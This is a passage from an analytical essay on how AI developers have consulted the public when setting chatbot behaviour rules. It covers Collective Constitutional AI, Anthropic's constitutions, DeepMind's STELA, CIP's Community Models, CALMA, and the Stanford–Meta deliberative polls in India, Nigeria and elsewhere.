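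Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not distort the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But people can hear of ChatGPT without reading about it or discussing it at home, so the filter removed many of those with the least experience of AI. They may still have to deal with it at a clinic or a benefits office, and their views may well differ. In Anthropic's later survey with YouGov, Americans who did not use AI were considerably more worried about jobs than those who used it every day at work.

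Participants also had to read at least 30 statements on a screen. The sample included the right proportion of people on low incomes, but it may still have left out people who read poorly, because better readers with the same incomes could have taken their places.

The team relied on PureSpectrum's demographic categories, so it did not track race. It had data on age, gender and income but chose not to break down the results by group, both to protect privacy and to avoid suggesting that a few participants spoke for a whole demographic. These are respectable reasons, especially where a group has only a handful of members, but readers cannot tell from the published results whether poorer participants wanted something different. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a breakdown could help ensure that marginalised people are represented.

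Counting the "pass" votes would have avoided most of these privacy problems. If many people passed on a statement, they may not have understood it or had any experience of it, which would be useful to know before running the process elsewhere. Huang and colleagues left this analysis outside the scope of their study but published the data for others to use.

For communities where few people have used generative AI, Huang and colleagues recommend teaching people more about what it can and cannot do, allowing more time for deliberation, and adapting the language and presentation to local norms. This is good advice, but it raises the same difficulty as Nussbaum's example from Andhra Pradesh, since whoever explains the technology also influences what people ask of it. A written vote would still exclude many people. Fieldworkers could read the statements aloud, but 30 abstract sentences are a lot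 to judge by ear, and people might agree out of courtesy. CIP hoped that communities would use such techniques to train models suited to their own needs, an idea it took further in its Community Models project. Inviting more people through an open website also means that organised groups can flood the vote.

### One principle out of 75

Participants read in the instructions that they were voting on rules "which we will use to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", and that the chatbot would be widely used. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a memo about the experiment for policymakers, credits the method with increasing representation and accountability. But the model trained on all 75 principles was a research model, and Anthropic was free to decide what to do with the principles afterwards.

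Anthropic adopted one of the public's principles. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the technical description of the models Anthropic released that March, reports a new principle instructing Claude to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Most of the other principles were ones Anthropic had published in May 2023. The new principle drew on three participants' statements, and none of the seed statements mentioned disability. It also filled a gap in Anthropic's own list, which may be why staff chose it.

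Anthropic adds that the disability principle lowered stereotype bias. The 2023 experiment alone cannot show this, because the two models' constitutions differed in more than that principle. Testing the claim would require two models that differ only in the disability principle. Participants also had less power than the voting suggests. They could shape the list of 75 principles, but staff decided which ones would be used in a product, so the exercise ranks as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

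*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., January 2026) replaced the list with a long explanation of the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, justifies the change by arguing that a model should handle new situations better if it understands why the company wants something than if it applies separate rules. The announcement mentions feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but no public vote.

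The text that Anthropic's website shows by default, with three more technical sections collapsed, does not mention disability or the 2023 experiment. The closest passages are in a list of values for Claude to weigh, including equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups. A capable model might infer from these that it should adapt to a blind user. Still, there is some reason to regret losing the specific principle. As *C3AI* recounts, Kundu and colleagues found in 2023 that a few general principles were enough to make an assistant relatively harmless, but that specific ones gave better control over the details of its behaviour. A disabled user could also cite a specific principle in a complaint.

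Anthropic's position on medical advice has moved closer to the public's. Its 2023 constitution told the model not to give medical advice, though it could discuss general questions. The public's 75 principles contain no such restriction, and voters rejected the statement "AI should not give advice". The 2026 document treats excessive caution about medical questions as a fault. Neither text connects this change to the vote, and Anthropic had other reasons to make it, including wanting a more useful product. The same is true of the 2026 passages on political balance, which resemble the public's principles on impartiality.

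Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to consider standards that a user would not think to mention even if asked, which are very close to tacit needs. Their example is a programmer who would not want Claude to switch programming languages. The same instruction could apply to a caller with a sick buffalo, but Claude would first need to know what such callers usually leave out.

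## Two projects with groups that are seldom heard: STELA and Community Models

Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already tried Huang and colleagues' idea of showing people examples of a model's behaviour. In *STELA* (2024), they asked members of four groups in the United States to judge short conversations with a chatbot, and derived rules from what people said. CIP's *Community Models* describes a project that still used written principles but got them from particular communities, including people returning from long prison sentences.

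### Forty-four people and some awkward conversations

Bergman and colleagues recruited 12 women, 12 Southeast Asians, 11 African Americans and 9 Latinas and Latinos. Between December 2022 and March 2023, each group had two online sessions of 90 minutes, with four to six different people in each. A professional moderator led the discussion, and participants earned $150. The researchers wanted conversations that people might disagree about, so they produced them in stages:

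1. Four experts on online abuse, with backgrounds such as journalism and civil rights law, listed stereotypes and hostile language about the groups.
2. A language model played both a user trying to provoke a chatbot and the chatbot itself, with each theme as a starting point.
3. The researchers went through hundreds of results per theme and picked six to ten conversations for each session. They left out obviously harmless and very offensive ones.
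4. Participants rated each conversation from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" before the session and gave their reasons. They then discussed it and rated it again in private.

In one conversation for the Southeast Asian sessions, a user from a rural part of the region asks about a scholarship for a doctorate at Berkeley, and the chatbot says the user is probably eligible. When the user mentions five years of work as a software engineer, the chatbot replies that the user no longer counts as underprivileged. One participant said the chatbot should have admitted it could not tell and referred the user to someone who could. Another worried that a careless answer about costs might put someone off higher education.

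In the African American sessions, one chatbot answer attributed the shortage of African Americans in tech to unequal access to computers and the internet. A participant called this "partly correct", but said it ignored the poorer services that states provide to black schools. In the women's sessions, participants discussed an answer that attributed the pay gap to the time women take off work to have children. They objected that it left out women without children.

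People would probably not have made these remarks if someone had asked them to write principles. They might have written "be accurate", but the answer about computers was already accurate. Seeing the conversation let them say what the answer lacked. The method might also suit people who read poorly, because a fieldworker could play them the conversations. This study did not test that, since its participants spoke fluent English, filled in a survey and joined a video call.

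### What happened to the remarks

Two of the researchers independently turned complaints and suggestions into draft rules. For example, when a participant said that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", they wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They kept any rule that either of them had found, merged similar ones from different groups, and ended up with 38. Four outside experts then compared the rules with the participants' own words. The researchers did not ask the participants to check the rules, though it would have been simple to do so.

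Merging removed much of the detail. Three groups had objected to chatbots guessing what users are like or want, and their objections became a rule against assuming anything about a user's identity, preferences or intentions that the user has not stated. This rule is easier for an engineer to apply than "be respectful". But it might not have prevented the scholarship answer, because the user had stated the relevant facts and the chatbot's mistake was about the scholarship. A separate rule on citing sources would have been more likely to help.

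Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, also criticise the merging, because it leaves little room for disagreement and produces rules meant to apply everywhere. One of the 38 rules is that a chatbot should not pretend to know the user personally. This makes sense for a benefits helpline, but not for a video game character who is supposed to be the player's old friend.

The conversations and comments may therefore be more useful to a developer than the rules. *CommunityBench* (2026), which tests how well models match the views of Reddit communities, found that models did better with a community's raw conversations than with a summary. A developer could keep the scholarship conversation as a test case, with the participants' objections attached.

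### How the rules compared with the developers' own

Bergman and colleagues sorted their rules into ten categories. They did the same with the rules in Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and those for DeepMind's earlier chatbot Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows the share of each set's rules in eight of these categories. Some rules count in more than one category.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
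|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humble (no unfounded assumptions) | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Factual | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Honest (no deceit about being an AI) | 10.6% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Respectful of human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Deferential to humanity | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

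The researchers conjecture that the participants cared so much about impartiality because others often dismiss what people like them say about their own lives. But the choice of conversations could explain much of this concern. The experts had supplied stereotypes, the model had worked them into its answers, and people objected to the bias. The researchers had also removed the most offensive conversations, so people had less reason to ask for rules against harm. Since the conversations were chosen for offensive speech, the lack of any rule on privacy does not show that participants cared less about it than Anthropic did.

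The categories also exaggerate the difference. A STELA rule against prejudice towards racial or religious groups counts as "impartial", but the researchers list freedom from discrimination under human rights. Anthropic's constitution had a principle on discrimination, so its zero for impartiality is misleading.

Comparing the four groups is even harder, because each discussed different conversations, and with about ten people in a group, one talkative participant could account for several rules. For example, the women's sessions led to four rules about being considerate, while the Latino and Southeast Asian sessions led to none. The Southeast Asian sessions led to eight rules on helpfulness, the most of any group. The groups' more specific requests are easier to trust. Latino participants rejected the term "illegal aliens", for instance, and African Americans did not want a chatbot to infer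 race from skin colour. All four groups wanted the chatbot to provide accurate facts with sources, to avoid stereotypes and not to give opinions.

The study did not train a model on the rules, so it does not show whether they would protect these groups better than a developer's own rules.

### Constitutions that work without training

Each group in Community Models drew up its constitution with Polis and group-aware consensus, as in Collective Constitutional AI. CIP at first planned to train a small open model, Mistral 7B, on each group's constitution. It was already considering written instructions instead, because nobody was sure how a constitution changes a model's behaviour. The system it built leaves the model's training alone and applies the constitution each time someone asks a question:

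1. The model analyses the question in the light of the constitution.
2. It drafts an answer.
3. It checks the draft against the principles.
4. It revises the draft and shows the result to the user.

This resembles the drafting and criticism in Anthropic's original training method, except that the model does it for every answer and learns nothing from it. A group can change a principle and see the effect at once. The method has two drawbacks: each answer takes more computing, and the principles only help if the model identifies which of them matter.

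A constitution also can't give a model knowledge it lacks. A group of Sri Lankan journalists who cover technology policy wanted a model fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English that could explain technical ideas with local examples and handle personal data in line with Sri Lankan law. A principle can require a model to answer in Sinhala, but the answers will still be poor if the model doesn't know the language well.

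A second group, Nigerian influencers, wanted the model to warn about privacy, misinformation and cultural or religious offence, and to recommend local solutions before outside ones. Nigerians and Sri Lankans have had little influence on the main AI companies, but both groups were articulate. The journalists write for a living, and the influencers mention millions of followers when they describe themselves in CIP's *Community Model Library*. Both groups have more in common with the video makers in Moola's study, who write scripts, than with a farmer who cannot read.

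### A lawyer before the parole officer

The third group was the Second Life Project, a community in San Francisco for people who have served long sentences. Its founder, a neuroscientist, described it around 2020 in a funding application, MIT Solve's *The Second Life Project*. The community had grown out of a weekly Dungeons & Dragons game and ran shared houses without managers. Almost all of its formerly imprisoned members were on parole, and all their therapists had required them to give up some confidentiality as a condition of treatment. One founding member had been released after 22 years in prison, then sent back a year later for breaking parole.

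The *Community Model Library* records two questions that the project tried on Claude and ChatGPT. One asked for advice on returning to society after a life sentence, and the other asked what someone on life parole in San Francisco should do about a charge of driving under the influence. Both chatbots gave stock answers, similar to what the parole department already told people. The group wanted a model that would always recommend contacting a lawyer before talking to the parole officer.

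A parole officer can start the process that sends someone back to prison, so a frank call made in a panic may do lasting damage. Most people who write rules for chatbots have never been in this position and would think of the officer as a source of help. CIP argues that a panel of outside experts would probably have missed this need. A defence lawyer could probably have told them about it, but few panels would have thought to invite one. However, parole conditions commonly require people to report an arrest promptly, so a good answer would also warn the user that there may be a deadline and that the call to a lawyer can't wait.

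Members also wanted advice on extreme isolation and on the lack of physical touch. They wanted somewhere to ask about pronouns and gender, because ideas about both had changed while they were in prison and they did not want to offend anyone.

However, a constitution only affects what a chatbot says. It cannot make the chatbot safe to confide in, because a court may still be able to order the company to hand over the conversation. For therapy, the founder proposed employing people trained in both law and social work, so that lawyer–client privilege would protect what members told them.

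The rule about lawyers seems to have come more from the test questions than from the vote, since it already appears in the group's statement of what it wanted from a model, directly after the disappointing answers. If so, although the project was about writing principles, its most useful rule came from doing roughly what the STELA participants did, looking at an answer and saying what was wrong with it.

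### Enthusiasm for the constitution, but not for the chatbot

CIP reports two disappointments. People came up with abstract values before concrete needs. They agreed easily on "be fair" or "be respectful", but found it much harder to say what these values meant for a chatbot's answers or where current models fell short. CIP now recommends starting with questions that ChatGPT keeps getting wrong for a particular community.

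The groups were also enthusiastic about writing their constitutions but made little use of the chatbots afterwards. CIP gives no figures. In 2024, CIP hoped community input would offer a midpoint between a model tailored to one person and one that suits the average person. It now thinks a personal chatbot was the wrong place to try this, because people mostly use AI alone and can tell an ordinary chatbot what they want.

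That explanation is plausible, but so are others. The community chatbots were on a separate website and may have been slower or less capable than the ones people already used. CIP lists side-by-side comparisons with ordinary models as future work, so it is unclear whether the constitutions improved the answers.

Low use is also a poor measure of the value of a rule like the one about lawyers. Someone on parole might need it only once, on the night of an arrest, and the answer could still be the most important one they ever get from a chatbot. They would probably ask whichever chatbot they normally use, so the rule would do more good in Claude or ChatGPT, as an instruction for any user who mentions being on parole, than in a model built for one community.

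### Letting people name the dimensions

Developers usually choose the qualities they judge a model on. *Desired behaviors*, a study of ethics in machine learning, traces the common trio of "helpful, honest and harmless" to a 2021 paper by Anthropic researchers, who picked these words partly because they were "simple and memorable". In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) let participants choose the qualities instead. They tried this with a chatbot that taught history to secondary school pupils. One group had 11 MIT students, all US citizens, and the other had 15 professionals from India.

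The researchers explained the method with examples from an unrelated subject, to avoid suggesting answers. Participants then asked the chatbot whatever they liked. The Americans asked about the assassination of Malcolm X, for instance, and the Indians about colonial rule and Kashmir. Participants labelled the chatbot's answers in their own words, grouped the labels, and met to agree on a list of dimensions with definitions and examples.

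The MIT students all labelled the same answer about Thanksgiving, using labels such as "factual", "dry", "incomplete" and "racially biased". Both groups often wrote "bias", but the Indian participants mostly meant religious or colonial bias, while the Americans meant racial bias and cultural framing. A researcher who only counted the labels would have missed this difference.

The Americans settled on six dimensions and the Indians on eleven. Both lists included sources, empathy and how difficult an answer is to understand. The Indian list also covered whether the chatbot notices a false premise in a question, whether it tells pupils how to think, and which school of thought its answer follows. Starting from "helpful, honest and harmless" would probably not have led anyone to the last of these, which a teacher could use to show pupils how different historians explain the same event.

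The pilot was small, with only six Americans and 12 Indians in the final discussions, and Soni and colleagues did not intend the groups to be representative. Both had too many men, and neither was recruited from the teachers and pupils who would use such a chatbot. The Indian list may be longer partly because technical problems left that group less time to combine its labels. Even with this open method, the researchers taught people what sort of answer to give. Early labels included "summary" and "introduction", and participants began to name values only after the researchers had changed the training.

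A dimension such as "empathy" is also not yet a behaviour target, because it does not specify how much sympathy a history tutor should express, or for whom, when a pupil asks about Kashmir. One participant found dimensions and targets hard to separate, because people tend to notice a dimension when they already have a position on it.

### Should communities control their own models?

Peter and Devlin argue that none of this is enough unless communities also get to decide how a model should behave in specific uses that affect them. A model learns from a huge range of views, and the company that aligns it decides which of them it repeats or suppresses. Other companies build on the same few models, so that decision spreads widely. Consulting more people may improve the company's rules, but the company still chooses which rules to use, as Anthropic did after its public vote.

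Community Models gives two invented examples. In the first, a community trains a small file of changes that a games company can add to a shared model, so that characters from that community speak in ways its members recognise. The community licenses the file and can withdraw it if members dislike the story. The second example is a chatbot that advises voters. Here the paper favours a central process involving parties, citizens and independent monitors, because a separate chatbot for each party could deepen political divisions.

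*AI as commons* describes a real case of local control in New Zealand. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, collected 310 hours of speech from 2,500 people in ten days, with the community's consent. It trained its own model to help revive the Māori language, and wrote a licence to prevent others from using the recordings against the community. Unlike the Community Models chatbots, this model met a need that its makers already knew they had. Te Hiku also had technical staff and its own hardware, which most communities lack.

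Communities that control a model's wording may still have no say in the larger decisions. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) compares three cases of public participation in government technology. The official records consistently left out the contributions that would have constrained the institutions most, such as a demand not to use a system at all. Communities had real influence only where political organising had given them legal authority outside the institution. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) proposes paid community bodies with authority, guaranteed by contracts or regulation, over when a high-risk system may be used.

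Members of a community disagree with each other, which is a difficulty for all these proposals. Around 2020, the Second Life Project had about 150 members, of whom only about 50 had been in prison. If everyone had voted, the people with the most at stake would have been outnumbered. Peter and Devlin would let a dissenting subgroup make its own version of a game character. That works for games, but a school can hardly run a different tutoring system for each group of parents who disagree.

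Some members also have more influence than others. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that well-funded institutions can dominate the agenda in participatory projects, and Soni and colleagues note that group discussions can reproduce society's inequalities. A village meeting where men do most of the talking might vote that an assistant should tell a husband what his wife has asked. Peter and Devlin acknowledge that people could use cultural values to justify oppression in this way. Smaller meetings for women would help, but some protections, such as the privacy of a woman's questions, should not depend on a community vote.

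Many people may also prefer the general product, as the Community Models groups apparently did. *STEER-BENCH* (2025) tested 13 models and found that examples from a community could shift a model towards that community's views, and that larger models adapted better. A group might therefore get most of what it wants by giving a good general model some well-chosen examples. But *CommunityBench* found that models matched small communities less accurately than popular ones, so the groups that general models serve worst probably also have the fewest examples to offer and the least money to build an alternative.

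Community control seems most worthwhile where people cannot switch to another system. CIP now suggests using its method for tutoring across a school district, triage in a hospital or legal tools in a court. The three projects it describes all produced personal chatbots, so it has not yet shown that the method would work better in these settings. The people in the Second Life Project can ignore a chatbot that gives bad advice about parole, but they could not if the parole department required them to use it. A right to approve or reject the chatbot's rules would then matter much more to them, though the department would also have the most reason to refuse them that right.

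## Deliberative polls on AI in India, Nigeria, South Africa, Saudi Arabia and Turkey

Participants in a deliberative poll are meant to represent a whole population, including people who have never thought about the subject, whereas the groups in Community Models spoke only for themselves. The organisers inform participants about the subject before recording what they want. Informing them is, in principle, a good remedy for inexperience, one of the four reasons people can't say what they need from AI. Stanford University and Meta have run such polls on AI since 2023, and in October 2024 they held them in five countries that AI companies had seldom consulted.

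### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, an American political scientist, devised the deliberative poll in the late 1980s. He thought that ordinary polls too often question people who have had neither time nor reason to think about the subject. His version has seven parts:

1. A polling firm recruits a sample that should resemble the population, ideally at random.
2. Everyone answers a first survey. In Meta's forums this happened before participants saw any briefing material, according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of how opinions changed there.
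3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Outside advisers check it for balance.
4. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, which do not have to agree on anything.
5. Each group picks questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answer them in a session for everyone.
6. Participants answer the survey again.
7. A control group answers both surveys and takes no part in anything else.

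The control group shows how far opinions would have moved without the event, because of the news or because people had already seen the questions once. If support for a proposal rises by 12 points among participants and by 4 among controls, the organisers can attribute about 8 points to the event.

Fishkin claims to show what the public would think if everyone had balanced information, time, and people of other views to talk to. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) objects that this public is hypothetical and chooses among options fixed in advance. Both points matter for behaviour targets. A company might well want a rule that people would accept once they understood it, but the woman with the sick buffalo will call without having heard the briefing. Participants in a deliberative poll can put questions to the experts but can't add proposals, whereas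 the Americans who voted on Polis could add their own statements.

Meta's forums take place on a website that its developers describe in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026). Each room holds 8 to 15 people and has no human moderator. In a Finnish experiment, not having one made little difference to opinion shifts. To speak, a participant clicks a button, waits in a visible queue and then has 45 seconds. Someone who has been silent for about three minutes gets an on-screen prompt, sometimes with an argument the group has neglected. Near the end, participants type questions for the experts, rank them and choose two.

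This leaves participants little time to talk. In October 2024, 911 people had a place in a room, slightly more than the 887 in Meta's results. Published results usually count only people who finished both surveys. The 911 spent 1,851 hours in the rooms, or about two hours each out of a scheduled three. The rooms were scheduled for 178 hours in total, and normally only one person speaks at a time, so the average participant could talk for at most 12 minutes, including introductions. With 19 proposals to discuss, a participant could raise a few worries but would hardly have time to explain something like how their family shares a phone.

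### The October 2024 forum

Meta (2024) said it chose the countries to include regions that discussions of innovation had historically left out. Participants discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, such as making a booking. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) treats the forum as five independent deliberations, because the organisers recruited each country's sample separately. Across the five countries, 1,033 people served as controls.

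Participants rated 19 proposals about how agents should interact with users and how far they should adapt to each one. The lab's parent centre at Stanford, CDDRL, summarises the results in *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. On memory, people preferred agents that let users actively choose what to store over agents that remember by default or ask only once. They wanted to know what an agent had done for them and when it was responding to their emotions. They were more willing to let an agent help with a personal relationship if the other person knew about it. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing an answer. The American voters and the designers of the Bengali farm adviser had arrived at the same rule in other ways.

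In India, approval rose most for letting users select and update their data settings. Serban reports in *Deliberating AI in India* that it rose by 17.9 per cent, presumably meaning percentage points. Support fell for proposals that let agents act on their own without guaranteeing transparency. These preferences are sensible, but the proposals in Stanford's summary all assume one user per device. If a woman shares a phone with her husband's family, letting the user choose what the agent remembers may mean that her husband chooses.

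General opinions of AI also changed. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's report on a later forum about AI glasses and other wearables includes a table that combines answers to three questions on whether AI has a positive impact on a person's everyday life, work and personal life.

| Country | Positive before | Positive after | Change in points, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +12 |
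| Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +12 |
| Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8 |
| India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +12 |
| South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1 |

The table has no figures for the control groups, and neither Stanford's summary nor Meta's account of the forum includes them. The wearables report compares participants and controls by age, sex, schooling, place of residence and opening opinions, but its own results also omit the controls' second set of answers. The 12 points in India are therefore the whole change over the period, and deliberation may have caused only part of it.

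Even a full comparison would be weakened by uneven participation. In the 2023 forum, 74 per cent of the controls completed their second survey, but only 39 per cent of the people invited to deliberate took part. A weekend of discussion takes more enthusiasm than a survey, so the two groups may have differed by the end in ways that age and schooling don't capture. Gelauff and colleagues mention a better design, used by Arnesen and colleagues, in which two groups deliberate on different topics and each serves as the other's control.

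### Who was in the samples

Serban gives three figures for India: 1,068 people in the first survey, 570 in the participant and control groups, and 271 who completed the survey after deliberation. The 570 are probably everyone who finished, including the 271 who deliberated. That would leave 299 controls, or 1.1 for every participant, close to the ratio of 1.2 in the forum as a whole. On this reading, the main drop was from 1,068 to 570, and it is unclear how many of those 498 people refused and how many the organisers never invited. A less likely reading is that more than half of the 570 dropped out.

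The 2023 forum, held in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, is more clearly documented. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in online panels. Only 5,476 were interested in joining online discussions. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the rest as controls, and 1,545 took part. More than nine in ten of the people interviewed did not take part, most of them because they did not want to join.

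YouGov weighted the results to match each population by age, gender and education, and Chang and colleagues conclude that they apply to the general public. But the American participants seem to have had more experience of AI than the public did. Before the event, 59.5 per cent of them had used ChatGPT or something similar, whereas the Pew Research Center found that only 18 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT in July 2023 and 23 per cent in February 2024. Chang and colleagues report, somewhat reassuringly, that users and non-users held similar views and moved in the same direction, though non-users were rather more cautious. However, these non-users had volunteered for a weekend of online discussion, so they may not be typical of people who avoid AI.

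Stanford's summary of the 2024 forum describes the participants as representative of the general population but specifies this only for gender. It also describes the participant and control groups as balanced, which makes them comparable with each other but not necessarily representative of their country. Large majorities had used AI before, including nearly 70 per cent in Turkey. Participants varied in education and included both urban and rural residents, but the summary does not give the shares. India's 2011 census counted 69 per cent of the population as rural and about 35 per cent of women and girls aged seven and over as illiterate. An Indian sample would have to come near those figures to represent people like the buffalo keeper.

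The choice of languages makes this unlikely. Participants deliberated in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, so those in Nigeria and South Africa presumably used English. Fewer than one in ten South Africans mainly speak English at home, and Hindi is the mother tongue of about 44 per cent of Indians. Many more people speak English or Hindi as a second language, but someone who speaks only Gujarati could not have taken part.

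Meta provides devices, internet access and childcare to participants who need them. This must help some people, especially mothers, but Meta doesn't publish how many receive this support. If recruiters drew on online panels again in 2024, the devices went mostly to people who could already get online. Gelauff and colleagues also list the lack of a quiet room as an obstacle, and a borrowed tablet doesn't solve that or help someone who struggles to type a question for the experts. The 2023 briefing was 50 pages long, though it also came in video versions.

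Even when people with little schooling take part, there may be too few of them to learn much from. In the American sample for the wearables forum, 24.3 per cent lived in rural areas, compared with 20 per cent in the 2020 census, though the definitions may differ. But only 4.3 per cent, or roughly 14 of 319 people, had not finished high school, which is about half the national share. After deliberating, this group gave an average of 1.1 out of 10 to the proposal that companies should decide how people use AI glasses in public, while better-educated groups gave averages of 2.8 to 4.1. Companies should want to know whether people with the least schooling trust them least, but 14 answers are too few to tell.

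Deliberative polling can include such people. In 2014, Fishkin and researchers at Makerere University held two in-person polls in Bududa and Butaleja, rural districts of eastern Uganda where many residents have little schooling. Randomly selected participants discussed floods, landslides, resettlement and population growth. In *Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa* (2017), the organisers reported that the samples matched the local population and that opinions changed substantially, for reasons they could identify. A 2015 poll in Tamale, in northern Ghana, covered water, sanitation and food.

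The people of Bududa knew about landslides from experience, but many villagers would come to a poll on AI without ever having used it. The Banjara workshops showed that a briefing, even on film, is a weak substitute for an afternoon with a working assistant. Besides briefing people, organisers could let them try an assistant in their own language before the discussion. Where people live too far apart to bring together, audio-only discussion is a cheaper option. In a randomised trial on agricultural policy in Nepal, described by Gelauff and colleagues, Reul and colleagues compared meetings in person with an audio-only version of the Stanford platform, and opinions shifted in mostly similar ways.

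### The forums of November 2025

Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Stanford's next forum on AI agents, which had 503 participants from the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names some of those who vetted the briefing, including CIP and academics from two Indian institutions. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of agents doing medical and financial tasks. They became more open to medical and financial tasks if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action.

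This is close to a usable target. A payment assistant, for instance, could read out the amount and recipient and wait for a yes. The published summaries give no percentages, but a separate survey that fed into the forum found a similar preference. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, around eight in ten of more than a thousand people in various countries preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes settings, even if this makes them slower.

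Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants in both countries also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it, rather than guessing from their location or language. An agent that assumes a Gujarati-speaking caller is a Hindu vegetarian would be making such a guess. Asking adds another question at the start of the call, which the caller might not welcome with a sick animal beside her.

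The wearables forum took place in the same month, also in the United States and India, and its American results are published in full. One proposal was that AI glasses should always be processing their surroundings and decide for themselves when to record. Opposition rose from 54.7 to 72.7 per cent, while the share who didn't know or didn't answer fell from 13.3 to 3.9 per cent. On nearly every proposal, most people who had no opinion before the discussion had one afterwards. Deliberation is supposed to help people who lack experience form an opinion, and a one-off survey would not have done so. But the second survey came at the end of the event, so these totals don't show whether people will keep the views they formed.

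Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* also reports that Americans wanted individuals to decide how to use AI wearables in public, while Indians slightly preferred the government to decide. A single rule based on the combined sample would have hidden this difference.

Stanford announced another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies, but seems not to have published results yet. In July 2026, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a symposium, *Understanding AI Adoption*, for industry leaders and researchers on trust in AI and the obstacles to its adoption.

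### Who set the questions, and why people warmed to AI

Meta has a strong interest in what these forums find, and it helps design them. It picked the four countries for the 2023 forum. Democracy Technologies, an online magazine that observed that forum, reports that Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the topics with Stanford. Meta says it develops the briefing material with Stanford and other outside experts. An advisory committee then checks the material and supplies many of the experts for the question sessions.

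*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines forums of this kind commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Canning Malkin told Democracy Technologies that agenda-setting raises the question of who ultimately holds power. Malkin said that governments also limit what a deliberation can cover before anyone has chosen the participants, and that private firms complicate this further. The 2024 proposals fit this description, since those in Stanford's summary cover how an agent should behave but not whether WhatsApp should have one at all.

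Stanford argues that the procedure protects participants from being steered because they hear both sides of each proposal, question competing experts and fill in the survey on their own. After the wearables forum, most American participants agreed that the platform tried to make sure they considered opposing arguments, but 20 per cent thought it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has also promoted the forums to companies on commercial grounds. In *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, which announced the industry-wide forum, the lab promised better "product market fit" as well as trust and legitimacy.

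The rise in India from 71.3 to 83.1 per cent has several possible explanations. People may have learned what AI can do for them, which is a good reason to think better of it. More of them had used it by the second survey, and in Turkey the share who had ever done so rose from nearly 70 to 84 per cent. Courtesy bias could also produce a rise, since participants had just spent hours at an event they enjoyed, organised by an AI company that wanted their opinion. The auto-rickshaw drivers in Bangalore preferred the interviewer's phone with much less encouragement. Discussing 19 ways to design an agent may also make agents seem normal, even if the briefing treats each one fairly.

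The briefings did not work very well if they were simply advertising. South Africans barely changed their views, while Nigerians changed theirs a lot after discussing the same proposals. In 2023, agreement that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. In 2025, American support for having no rules on AI glasses in public fell from 35.8 to 24.3 per cent. Participants left with a better opinion of AI and a stronger wish to control it, which could well be what an informed public thinks. The result is also convenient for Meta, because a company can meet a demand for control by adding settings.

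*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) provides some independent evidence about the proposals. In the study, 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six AI models. Most discussed topics from earlier deliberative polls, including 34 of the proposals from Meta's 2023 forum. After about ten minutes of chatting about these topics, people's opinions tended to shift in the same direction as those of the forum's American participants. People who chatted about travel instead showed no such pattern. The forum's format and Meta's sponsorship therefore can't be the only reasons for the shifts. But the chatbots also came from AI companies, including Meta, and may lean the same way as the briefing did. The study did not measure whether people became more favorable to AI in general.

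A more direct test would be to give half the rooms an equally accurate briefing on the same proposals, written by critics of the sponsor, and compare the two groups' final opinions. Stanford's platform already assigns people to rooms largely at random, so the main extra work would be writing the second briefing, though the companies would have to agree to it.

### What Meta did with the results

The sponsor also decides what to emphasise when it reports the results. Stanford's summary of the 2024 forum begins its findings with transparency, consent, security and privacy. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* begins with the public's support for "a vision for personalized AI" and then says that "personal superintelligence" is on the horizon. Both accounts include the condition that users must have control, so neither is false. But an engineer who read only one of them might choose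 a different feature to build first, such as memory after reading Meta's or the button that turns it off after reading Stanford's.

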